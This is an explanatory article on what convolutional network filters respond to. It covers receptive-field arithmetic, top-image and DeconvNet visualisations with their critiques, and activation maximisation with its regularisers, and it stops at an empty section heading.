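# Parts, objects or background: what convolutional filters respond to and what pictures of them can show

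## What a convolutional filter computes and how much of an image it sees

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly to recognise images. It passes a picture through a stack of layers, and most of the early and middle layers consist of filters, which are small arrays of numbers, called weights, that the network applies at every position of the layer's input. The weights start at random values, and training gradually adjusts them over many labelled pictures to make the network's answers more accurate. Training doesn't assign any filter a name or purpose, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a filter responds to. They usually do this by collecting the photographs that produce the strongest response or by synthesising an image that produces a strong one. Somebody then judges whether the result shows part of an object, a whole object, a texture or the surroundings.

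How much weight that judgement can bear depends on the arithmetic inside the filter and on how much of the photograph can reach it.

### From pixels to feature maps

To a computer a grey photograph is a grid of numbers, one per pixel. D2L's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through about the smallest convolution there is:

```
input       filter      output
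0 1 2       0 1         19 25
3 4 5       2 3         37 43
6 7 8
```

Lay the filter over the top left corner of the input, multiply each weight by the number beneath it and add up the products: 0×0 + 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×4 = 19. Move the filter one place to the right and the same sum gives 25. The two positions in the row below give 37 and 43. The output grid is the filter's feature map, and each number in it is an activation. A real layer also adds a constant, the bias, to every activation. (Papers call the filter a kernel, a channel or a unit, depending on the author.)

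The sums become informative when the weights form a pattern. D2L's next filter has two weights side by side, 1 and −1. On an image where white is 1 and black is 0, it gives 0 wherever two horizontal neighbours match, 1 where white turns to black and −1 where black turns to white. It also gives 0 at horizontal edges, so it detects only vertical ones. These weights can be learned instead of set by hand. Ten steps of training on examples of input and output brought one version from random weights to about 1.04 and −0.93.

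A rectifier then replaces every negative number in the convolution's output with zero, so the edge filter still responds to white-then-black but its negative response to black-then-white is lost. An activation of zero can therefore mean that the patch was blank or that it held the exact opposite of the filter's pattern.

*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) sums up the convolutional layer in two principles, local connectivity and weight sharing. Each activation depends only on a small patch of the input, and each filter applies the same weights to every patch. So if a wheel moves to the right in the photograph, the matching activation moves to the right in the feature map.

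A colour photograph has three grids, for red, green and blue, and a deeper layer receives one grid, called a feature map, from each filter in the layer before it. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that a filter has a separate slice of weights for each input grid, and that the network adds the slices' outputs together, position by position. A filter three wide and three high that reads 256 feature maps therefore has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights. It multiplies these weights by the activations of 256 other filters instead of by pixels, which is how a deep filter can come to respond to something as complicated as a wheel.

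Larger strides and pooling both shrink the feature maps. The stride is the number of places a filter moves at each step. Pooling slides a window over a feature map and keeps one summary number per window, usually the largest, so a small shift of the pattern within the window doesn't change the result. Older networks end with fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. These layers turn the last feature maps into one score per category.

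### The region that can affect an activation

An activation in the first layer depends on a patch of the image exactly as wide as the filter, and activations in deeper layers depend on larger patches. The theoretical receptive field is the whole region of the image that can affect one activation, however slightly. Its width can be derived in a few steps.

Suppose that each activation in some layer depends on a stretch of r_old pixels, and that a move of one place in that layer's map shifts the stretch by j pixels. A filter of width k in the next layer reads k neighbouring activations. The leftmost accounts for r_old pixels, and each of the other k − 1 adds j new pixels at the edge. Hence

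r_new = r_old + (k − 1) × j

where j is the product of the strides of all earlier layers. A pooling window counts as a filter for this purpose, and the calculation starts from a single pixel, with r = 1 and j = 1. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, give the rule in this layer-by-layer form.

The network that most of the early filter studies examined is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced. It has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and it won that year's ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled by the object they show, and the competition's training set holds about 1.3 million of them in 1,000 categories. Applied to AlexNet, the rule gives these widths in pixels:

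| Stage | Width k | Own stride | j from earlier stages | Receptive field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 51 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 163 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 195 |

Strides in the earlier layers account for most of the growth in the width of the image region a filter sees. A filter three wide adds 32 pixels to that width at conv3, but would add only 2 if it were applied directly to the photograph.

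AlexNet's first feature map is 55 activations wide. Its filters are 11 pixels wide and are applied every 4 pixels, so the input must be 54 × 4 + 11 = 227 pixels wide. A pool5 activation can in principle depend on 195 of those 227 pixels in each dimension, enough to cover almost any object in the frame.

Later networks have larger receptive fields. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) reduces the rule to a single sum and applies it to a range of models. VGG-16, a 16-layer network from 2014 that uses only 3 × 3 filters, has a receptive field of 212 pixels at its last feature map. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015 in which shortcuts add each block's input to its output, the figure is 483 pixels, about twice the width of the images it normally takes. The fourth network that recurs in this literature is GoogLeNet, built by a team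 at Google in 2014 and called InceptionV1 in many papers. It runs filters of several widths side by side, so paths with different receptive fields lead to the same activation. When those paths share the same centre, the widest one determines the receptive field.

### The region that does so noticeably

A pixel that can affect an activation may still affect it very little. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured the empirical receptive field, the smaller region that makes a noticeable difference to the activation. They used two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places, a collection of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories, such as bedrooms and streets.

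For each filter they picked, out of some 200,000 photographs, the ones that excited it most. They then covered a patch of 11 × 11 pixels with random values, ran the photograph through the network again and noted how far the activation changed. Moving the patch in steps of 3 pixels took about 5,000 altered copies of every photograph and produced a map of which places mattered. Finally they centred the maps on the position of the peak activation and averaged them. The widths, in pixels, came out as follows:

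| Stage | Theoretical | Measured, Places network | Measured, ImageNet network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

At pool1 the measured width nearly equals the theoretical width. At pool5 it is a little over a third of the theoretical width, with a spread of about 20 pixels either way. The training set made hardly any difference to the measured width.

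Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out why the gap between the theoretical and effective receptive fields widens with depth. In a network of four layers with filters two wide, every weight equal to one and no rectifier, each output depends on five neighbouring pixels. The number of routes from each pixel to the output is 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, so the middle pixel counts six times as much as either end. As layers are added, the counts approach a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers.

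Trained networks do not have uniform weights, and they do have rectifiers, so the proof covers them only loosely. The measurements point the same way, though. In a residual network that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes pixel by pixel, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. The region with noticeable influence was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after it. That training widened the region at all is worth keeping in mind, because it means the architecture alone doesn't settle the matter. (Luo and colleagues call this region the "effective" receptive field. Le and Borji use the same word for the theoretical one, so sizes from different papers need checking before anyone compares them.)

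The figure of 70-odd pixels is probably too low. The test covers one small patch at a time, so if either of two distant patches is enough to keep an activation high, covering just one changes little. Luo and colleagues' measure, the effect of a tiny change in one pixel, has a similar limitation. Neither method would detect that a filter uses many scattered cues if it needs only some of them.

Taken at face value, 72 pixels is just under a third of the width of AlexNet's input and about a tenth of its area. In a photograph that a car fills from edge to edge, a region of that size holds a wheel and some bodywork. In a street scene where the car is 60 pixels long, it holds the whole car and a strip of road. So whether a pool5 filter can respond to a whole object depends a good deal on how large the object is in the frame. Pictures in Places tend to show many smallish objects, while pictures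 in ImageNet tend to show one large one. This may be part of why people who labelled the filters for Zhou and colleagues named whole objects more often in the Places network. A filter can also fire on nearly every large car without covering the whole car, if a wheel is enough to identify the car.

### Parts, objects, textures and backgrounds

*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) defines semantic parts as regions of an object that people can interpret, such as a wheel or a leg. A part-level feature is then a filter's response to such a part, wherever it appears. An object-level feature is a response to a whole object of one kind across its poses and appearances, so a car filter would have to fire on both a parked hatchback seen from the side and an oncoming saloon. A texture feature is a response to a repeated local pattern,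 such as fur or wood grain, whatever the object's outline. A background feature is a response to an object's surroundings, such as grass, sky or road.

These categories can overlap. Grass is a texture by its look and a background by its role, and a filter that fires on grass under cows might or might not fire on a green carpet. The word "nameable" also matters, because a filter may be useful and still count as neither a part nor an object feature. Zhou and colleagues point out that the mouth, eyes and nose have names because they have functions, and that the pieces most useful for recognising a face could be quite different. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found filters in AlexNet that respond to pieces without names. Some fire on one portion of a part, like the bottom of a bicycle wheel, and others on several parts at once or on a region that includes a part and some of the background next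 to it.

### Three things "responds to wheels" can mean

The most common evidence that a filter responds to something, such as car wheels, is a handful of images. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues showed annotators the ten car photographs that activated a filter most, with the active regions highlighted, and asked whether at least seven of the ten regions covered the same thing. If all the regions lie on wheels, then wheels activate the filter most in pictures of cars, but the images don't show what it responds to at lower activations or in pictures of other subjects. One filter in their version of AlexNet responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats.

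The claim could also be about everything the filter responds to. Testing that requires photographs in which the wheels are already marked. PASCAL-Part adds pixel-by-pixel outlines of object parts to an existing set of photographs, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used 105 kinds of part from 16 classes of object. They treated every local peak in a filter's feature map as a detection, including weak peaks, and compared it with the outlined parts. Missed wheels and peaks on doors both count against the filter in this test. A filter can score perfectly on the ten-image test and do badly here, because ten images are a tiny and favorable selection from all its activations.

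The claim could also be that the network uses this filter's response to wheels to classify the picture as a car. Images of what excites the filter can't establish this. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested filters by ablation. They set one filter's feature map to zero, ran the network again and recorded how far the "car" score fell, averaged over the car photographs. Of the 256 filters in the fifth layer, only 7 had an effect on the car score that stood out from the noise. The strongest of them fired all over the body of the car, whereas for bicycles the filters that mattered most fired mainly on the wheels. So a filter could fire reliably on wheels in both kinds of picture but affect the "bicycle" score much more than the "car" score. A score that hardly moves is also hard to interpret, because a second wheel filter may compensate for the one set to zero.

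## Looking at a filter's weights and at the images that excite it most

The simplest way to examine a filter is to display its weights as an image, which works well in the first layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave AlexNet 96 first-layer filters, each an array of 11 × 11 × 3 numbers. The three slices correspond to red, green and blue, so rescaling the numbers is enough to produce a small colour image. This image shows the patch that excites the filter most among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, because the activation is a weighted sum of the pixels and is highest when they are proportional to the weights.

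Most of these pictures show an edge at some angle, a set of stripes or a contrast between colours. The mix depends on how the network is trained. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) describes an AlexNet trained without labels, in which most first-layer filters captured only colour. When the photographs went through a Sobel filter, which extracts edges, before reaching the network, it learned edge detectors instead.

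A second-layer filter in AlexNet has 5 × 5 × 48 weights and a third-layer filter has 3 × 3 × 256. Each of the third-layer filter's 256 slices corresponds to a feature map from the layer below instead of a colour. A program can print each slice as a grey square, but nobody can interpret the squares without knowing what the filters below respond to. Batra's lecture slides show such squares for the second and third layers of a small network, with the comment that they are "not that interesting".

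Some newer networks, called depthwise-separable, are the one exception. They split each convolution into a spatial filter that reads a single feature map and a separate step that mixes the maps. The spatial filters have one slice at every depth, so they can be viewed directly. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) builds on a clustering of millions of them, which fall into a few classes that resemble Gaussian blurs and their derivatives (smoothed edge detectors). Replacing the learned filters with idealised versions reduces the network's accuracy only slightly. A picture of a deep filter can show that it takes, say, a left-to-right difference of some feature map, but not what that map responds to.

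### The photographs at the top of the ranking

Researchers study a deep filter by finding the images that excite it most. They run the network over a large collection of photographs, record the filter's highest activation in each one and where it occurred, and keep the few photographs with the highest values. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) kept nine per filter from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. *NeurFlow* (2025) defines what a neuron responds to by its top images, and describes this as common practice.

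A whole photograph doesn't show which part of it excited the filter, so the usual display crops it to the filter's receptive field. That crop can still include several things. Zeiler and Fergus used a modified AlexNet with smaller filters and strides near the input. By the rule for receptive fields, an activation in its fifth convolutional layer can depend on a square 139 pixels wide, in an input 224 pixels wide. A square that size can contain a dog, the lawn and part of a fence. Another display masks out everything except the places where the activation is high, as *NeuronEye* (2026) does for the learned features of a vision-language system. The mask locates the activation, but the pixels that produced it may lie anywhere in the receptive field around that spot.

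### Tracing one activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know which pixels inside the patch had produced the activation. Their deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, runs the layers of a trained network in reverse:

1. Run the photograph through the network. At every max-pooling window, record which position held the largest value. These records are the "switches".
2. In the layer under study, keep the one activation of interest and set all the others to zero.
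3. Undo the pooling. If a window had held 0, 3, 1 and 2, put the value coming back down where the 3 was, and zeros in the other places.
4. Rectify, as on the way up.
5. Apply the transposed filters. Each value stamps a copy of the filter's weights, multiplied by that value, onto the maps below, and overlapping stamps add up. A value of 5 passing back through the edge filter with weights 1 and −1 leaves a 5 and a −5 side by side.
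6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer (without step 3 where there is no pooling) until the values land on pixels.

The next rectification sets the −5 to zero, unless it has already reached the pixels. Zeiler and Fergus include that step because feature maps never contain negative values, and they argue that reconstructions of them shouldn't either. They also tried passing the signal only where the forward rectifier had let one through, and the pictures were much less clear.

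That discarded variant is close to ordinary backpropagation, which computes the gradient: how much the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed that the two procedures are essentially the same except at the rectifier. Let y be the number that entered a rectifier on the way up and R the signal that arrives at it on the way down. The rules are:

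```
gradient                  pass R where y > 0
DeconvNet                 pass R where R > 0
guided backpropagation    pass R where y > 0 and R > 0
```

Guided backpropagation, introduced in 2014, combines the other two methods and gives still sharper pictures. Most of the later criticism depends on the seemingly technical difference between the three methods. The gradient is exactly defined as a rate of change, while the other two rules are justified largely by how good their pictures look.

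### From corners to dogs

For each filter in a random selection, Zeiler and Fergus printed the nine projections next to the nine patches. Second-layer filters responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. In the third layer, the projections showed text and textures such as mesh patterns. The fourth layer was more specific to particular classes, with dog faces and birds' legs. In the fifth layer, they saw whole objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs.

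This is where much of the belief that convolutional networks build objects out of parts comes from. The two researchers showed a random sample of filters, but the descriptions are their own reading of the pictures, and they counted nothing. "Whole objects" in particular may be too strong, since a filter that needs only a dog's head to respond could still produce a projection that covers the whole dog.

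The 2013 version of the paper contains one numerical test of the part idea. Zeiler and Fergus took five frontal photographs of dogs, covered the same facial feature in each, and checked whether the fifth layer's activations changed in the same directions from dog to dog. Their measure of disagreement was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random places. So the layer as a whole carries some information about which part is which. But the sample is small, and the test doesn't examine any single filter.

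The pictures also helped improve the network's design. In the original AlexNet, the first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and second-layer projections showed artefacts from the large stride. Zeiler and Fergus cut the first layer's filter width from 11 to 7 and its stride from 4 to 2. The share of validation photographs whose correct label was not among the network's five best guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

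### The grass filter

One fifth-layer filter shows most clearly what the method can add. Zeiler and Fergus report that its projections pick out the grass in the background and leave out the foreground objects. This is hard to see from the filter's nine patches alone, which appear to have little in common because the objects in them differ.

Someone who saw only the patches might have given up on interpreting this filter, or named it after an object that appeared in two of them. The projections improve on this by suggesting that the filter responds to grass in the background, which fits all nine patches. But several other hypotheses fit them equally well. The filter might respond to green. It might respond to any fine, upright texture, in which case it would also respond to fur or a shaggy rug. Or it might need an object standing out against an even surface, with the grass contributing most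 of the signal.

To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change the picture: cover only the grass, cover only the object, put the same animal on sand, and show an empty lawn. They then have to test the filter for grass the way Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested filters for object parts, using photographs with the grass outlined.

Zeiler and Fergus did run a covering test, but on other filters. For each of three photographs, they found the fifth-layer filter that responded most strongly, then slid a grey square across the image while recording that filter's total activation. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection, which was a Pomeranian's face in the first photograph, lettering on a car in the second, and faces in the third. They concluded that this validated their other projections too. The result does make those projections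 more credible, but one square can hide a dog's face, while grass surrounds an object, so a square that covers one tuft leaves plenty of grass to keep the filter active.

The same experiment shows why even a filter confirmed to respond to grass wouldn't prove that the network relies on grass to name the animal. In the car photograph, the strongest fifth-layer filter responded to the lettering, but covering the wheel changed the score for the correct label, "car wheel", the most. In the third photograph, the strongest filter responded to faces, but the classification, Afghan hound, depended on the dog.

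### What nine photographs leave out

In photographs, wheels come attached to cars and cows tend to stand in fields, so a filter's top images can't show which of the two it responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, give this as their main reason for synthesising images instead. But one of their own examples shows that photographs can sometimes make the distinction. A synthetic image for a filter in GoogLeNet suggested the top of a dog's head, while a more varied set of synthetic images suggested fur. The photographs that activated the filter included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur, which a dog-head filter should not respond to. A collection has to be large and unusual enough to include such a photograph. For the grass filter, the equivalent would be a photograph of a green carpet.

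The top nine activations also leave out nearly everything a filter does. The fifth layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has feature maps of 13 × 13, so each filter produces about 8.5 million activations across 50,000 photographs, and nine is roughly one in a million. *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025) displays filters sampled evenly from the most to the least strongly activated and, for each filter, a similarly even sample of images. Photographs near the top of a filter's ranking were more likely to share a pattern than those lower down. A large portion of the filters, those with low peak activations, showed only random features.

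A recent result happens to concern something close to grass. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) attaches a label to each of 64 neurons in a fully connected layer, then checks the labels on fresh images from a web search. The neuron labelled "field" fired on 94% of the pictures of fields. It also fired on 75% of the other pictures. "Field" might still be a fair name for what excites it most, but anyone who took its firing as a sign of a field would be wrong very often. (These neurons sit above the convolutional layers, so the figures don't carry over to filters directly.)

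Researchers don't have to look only at the extremes, and Olah and colleagues count it as an advantage of real photographs that they can show the whole range of activations. Showing only the extremes is a habit, and so is the choice of which filters to print. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* openly presents a selected sample, the top images for fifth-layer filters that "seem to be semantically coherent". Some of those filters responded to style, and two seemed to respond to background blur and depth of field, another kind of background feature that a viewer looking for objects would easily miss. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) notes that the interpretation of such pictures "remains largely qualitative".

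### How much of a projection comes from the filter

All this takes for granted that the projection at least displays the pixels that drove the chosen filter. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested that by swapping the filter. They ran a photograph through AlexNet, kept the recorded switches, and started the backward pass from the most active neuron, then from another neuron picked at random, then from a random positive mixture of all of them. The pictures barely differed, particularly those from the deepest layers. They concluded that the records from the forward pass determine most of the result, and that projections are "poor direct characterizations of neurons". The choice of photograph still carries information, since it comes from the top of that filter's ranking. The projection adds much less than it seems to. (They used the standard AlexNet and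 couldn't obtain Zeiler and Fergus's version, whose published projections look sharper.)

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why. Take a network with a single convolutional layer and random weights, and consider one patch x of the image. The backward pass paints onto that patch

```
sum over filters i of   h(v_i) × w_i × [filter i fired on x]
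```

where w_i is the filter's weights, v_i is the signal that reaches it from above, and the bracket is 1 or 0. Every filter that fired has weights that partly match the patch, because otherwise its sum of products would have been negative. In the other respects the weights are random, and over many filters those differences average out. What survives is the patch itself. This works only if the multipliers h(v_i) have the same sign. For the gradient h leaves v_i alone, positive and negative terms cancel, and the result is noise. Guided backpropagation sets negative signals to zero, so the terms add up to a copy of the input. For filters of 3 × 3 × 3 weights, around a thousand of them are enough for an error below 0.1.

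DeconvNet omits the bracket, so in this small network it too yields noise. Adding max-pooling restores the bracket's effect, because the switches send the signal to the largest activation in each window, which nearly always comes from a filter that fired. DeconvNet then behaves like guided backpropagation.

The experiments agree with the theory. In an untrained VGG-16 with random weights, both methods reproduced a photograph of a tabby in fine detail. In a trained VGG-16 the recovery was partial, because trained filters don't respond to every patch and the backward signal can't reach patches that produced no response. But the picture hardly depended on the output it was supposed to explain. Nie and colleagues compared projections from two randomly chosen class scores for each of 10,000 photographs and found only small differences, whereas the gradients differed greatly. They also altered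 a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat, and the projection stayed almost the same.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) extended the finding to a family of modified backward rules. On VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, all but one of the rules they tested, including DeconvNet's, produced pictures that did not depend on the weights in the later layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails this kind of check.

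Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) partly defend the pictures in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They accept that the pictures resemble the input and prove it under weaker assumptions. But they argue that people misread the pictures as importance scores, when they actually show which information from the image got through the layers. In a trained VGG-16, the projection for a photograph of a bird kept the bird's edges and lost the leaves and branches. By comparing starting points, they traced the loss of background to the higher layers. Destroying most of a layer's weights, rather than randomising them, did change the picture. Their analysis covers guided backpropagation and three related rules, but not DeconvNet. It also supports only a claim about many layers acting together, which is not much help to someone who wants to know about one filter.

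Nie, Sixt and Zheng and their colleagues started mainly from the network's final outputs, whereas Zeiler and Fergus started from single filters in the middle layers. A mid-level filter responds to a limited region of the image and has fewer layers below it, so its projection may be more specific. However, Mahendran and Vedaldi included AlexNet's last pooling layer in their swaps and found little specificity there. The reported projections left out the foreground objects, which is some support for the grass reading. A plain copy of the patch would have included these objects, whose outlines are usually its strongest edges. Either this filter's weights suppressed them, or the lower layers would have done so for any filter at that position. Projecting a few other fifth-layer filters from the same nine patches would show which, but Zeiler and Fergus report no such comparison.

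## Synthesising an image that excites a filter

Activation maximisation usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step so that a chosen filter responds more strongly. The basic method uses no photograph, so grass can't appear in the picture merely because cows tend to stand on it. Any grass comes from either the network's weights or the rules researchers impose to keep the picture legible, and it can be hard to tell which.

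### The objective and the loop

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. For a given unit they searched for

```
x* = the image x that maximises h(x), among images with ‖x‖ = ρ
```

Here h(x) is the unit's weighted sum plus its bias, and ‖x‖ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The norm has to stay fixed because doubling an image's contrast doubles a first-layer filter's weighted sum, so without a limit the search would never end. The search is a loop called gradient ascent:

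1. Fill the image with random values.
2. Run it through the network and compute the gradient of the unit's activation.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
4. Rescale the image to the average norm of the training images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more.

The calculation is nearly the same as the one used to train a network, except that the weights stay fixed. The method becomes useful above the first layer, where pictures of the weights no longer help.

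Erhan and colleagues used networks that weren't convolutional and small images, either handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or 12 × 12 patches of natural scenes. In the second and third layers they found corners and shapes resembling digits. They ran the loop from nine random starts per unit, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, since nothing guarantees that a deep unit's activation has a single peak. With 20 × 20 patches, the starts no longer led to the same pattern.

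Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to an ImageNet network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Instead of fixing the norm, they subtracted a penalty of λ‖x‖² from the quantity they were maximising. Most later work has this form:

```
maximise   a(x) − λR(x)
```

where a(x) is the activation of interest, R(x) is a penalty (a "regulariser") that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still states the problem this way, with a(x) as the summed activation of the neurons that contributed to a prediction.

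### One position, a whole feature map or a class

A filter produces a grid of activations, so researchers have to decide which number to maximise. If they choose a single position, only the pixels in that position's receptive field have any gradient. For a filter in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, the optimisation would change a square 99 pixels wide and leave the rest of the image as the initial noise. The result shows one instance of whatever excites the filter.

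For most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues maximised the whole feature map instead. A copy of the pattern at any position then raises the objective, so the picture fills up with repeated eyes or wheels. This repetition comes from the objective, and the filter may need only one eye to respond.

The whole-map objective can also make a shape detector look like a texture detector. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, by Cadena, Weis and colleagues, describes an example in VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. One filter responded most to a circular shape in the top right of its receptive field, with rays pointing to the bottom left. Optimising a larger image so that every window of it would excite the filter produced a field of slanted edges instead. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the same pixels have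 to serve as the top right of one window and the centre of another, and a shape that must sit in one particular place can't be in the right place in every window.

Cadena and colleagues measured this by dividing the average activation over all windows of the large image by the activation that individually optimised images produced. The ratio is high for a texture filter, such as one that responded to a dark grid at any position or angle, and lower for a shape filter. They found both kinds in the early layers of VGG-19, but hardly any texture filters in the corresponding layers of ResNet-50.

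The third choice is a class score, such as the one for "dumbbell", which depends on the whole image and on many filters at once, so the class pictures in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* show several aspects of an object in one image. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score rather than the probability that the network reports, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. If two classes have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%. Lowering the second score to −3 raises that probability to over 99% without changing the first score. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from raw scores, but they suggest the reason may be that probabilities are harder to optimise.

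### The dumbbells that came with arms

The best-known class pictures come from *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They started from noise, adjusted it towards a chosen class and required the image to have statistics like those of photographs, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. For "dumbbell", one of their networks produced four pictures that contained dumbbells, but with a weightlifter's muscular arm attached. They suggested that the network's training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

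That is a plausible reading, and few people would have suspected it from the network's accuracy alone. But the pictures visualise a class output, so they can't show what any single filter responds to. One filter might respond to bars with weights at the ends and another to forearms, with both adding to the same class score.

The pictures also don't show whether the network needs the arm to recognise a dumbbell. An arm may raise the dumbbell score, but that score may still be the highest of any class without one. Testing the network on photographs of dumbbells lying on a gym floor would answer the question, but Mordvintsev and colleagues report no such test.

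### Why the loop produces noise

When researchers run the loop on a convolutional network without any penalty, they get an image resembling coloured static, yet the filter responds to it strongly. Olah and colleagues report that a long enough run also brings out some of what the filter detects in photographs, but the static dominates.

Strides are partly to blame. Take a filter three pixels wide with every weight equal to one, and move it along a row two pixels at a time. Every second pixel lies under two positions of the filter and the pixels in between lie under only one. The gradient of the summed output along the row is therefore

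```
2 1 2 1 2 1 2 1
```

Repeatedly adding this gradient to the image produces fine stripes, or a checkerboard in two dimensions, even though the filter's weights contain no stripes. Max-pooling has a similar effect because the gradient reaches only the position that held the largest value in each window. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues say that strides and pooling are an important part of the explanation for the noise, but that they don't fully understand it.

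The loop can also produce images unlike any a camera would take. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and broad shapes hold most of the contrast. Training adjusts the weights on photographs only, so it has little control over how a filter responds to static, and thousands of tiny pixel changes can add up to a large activation. Adversarial examples, which are photographs altered imperceptibly so that a network mislabels them, exploit the same weakness. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, made some with essentially the same loop. In 30 steps, and without changing any pixel by more than 1% of its range, they could make ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet-50, label a photograph of a ladybird "monarch butterfly".

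### What the remedies add to the picture

Every method of reducing the noise builds assumptions about what images should look like into the optimisation loop, so the resulting picture reflects those assumptions as well as the filter.

One remedy is to penalise fine detail, usually with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after every step has much the same effect. Both suppress static, but they also suppress real edges, so the picture for a filter that responds to wire mesh may show soft blotches. A bilateral filter, which smooths within regions but not across strong edges, helps somewhat. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new regularisers to get clearer pictures at each layer.

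Other penalties affect the image more obviously. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies activation maximisation to a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The objective includes a small penalty on total pixel brightness to promote dark backgrounds. A viewer who didn't know about the penalty might conclude that the feature responds to bright things on black.

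To apply random jitter, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels before each step, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Static tuned to the exact grid of strides stops exciting the filter when the image moves relative to that grid, but an eye shifted by two pixels can still excite a filter that responds to eyes. The drawback is that jitter favours patterns that survive these changes, so if a filter does depend on exact position or angle, the picture will tend not to show it.

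Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the frame to fine ones a few pixels long. Another remedy, the Fourier parameterisation, has the loop adjust these waves instead of individual pixels, with the waves scaled so that a step of a given size changes the broad ones more. Olah and colleagues treated colour in a similar way, using the correlations between red, green and blue in the training photographs. The loop can still reach any image in principle, but their runs of 2,560 steps hadn't converged, so the path it takes matters a great deal. They couldn't say whether the parameterisation only speeds up the search or steers it towards smoother pictures.

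The strongest remedy is a learned image generator, a separate network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The loop adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a method that adjusts a text prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion until the picture excites the chosen neurons. These pictures look almost like photographs, but because the generator was trained on photographs, they also share their main drawback. If it draws a whole car for a wheel filter, the picture doesn't show whether the bodywork was needed to excite the filter.

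A picture that looks more natural may also excite its target less. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, tested this on class outputs of a vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolution. When they removed the random crops and the added noise from their own method, the average class score rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the pictures became less like real photographs by both of their measures. Removing the random transformations from the Fourier method had the same effect.

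### Edges, textures, patterns, parts, objects

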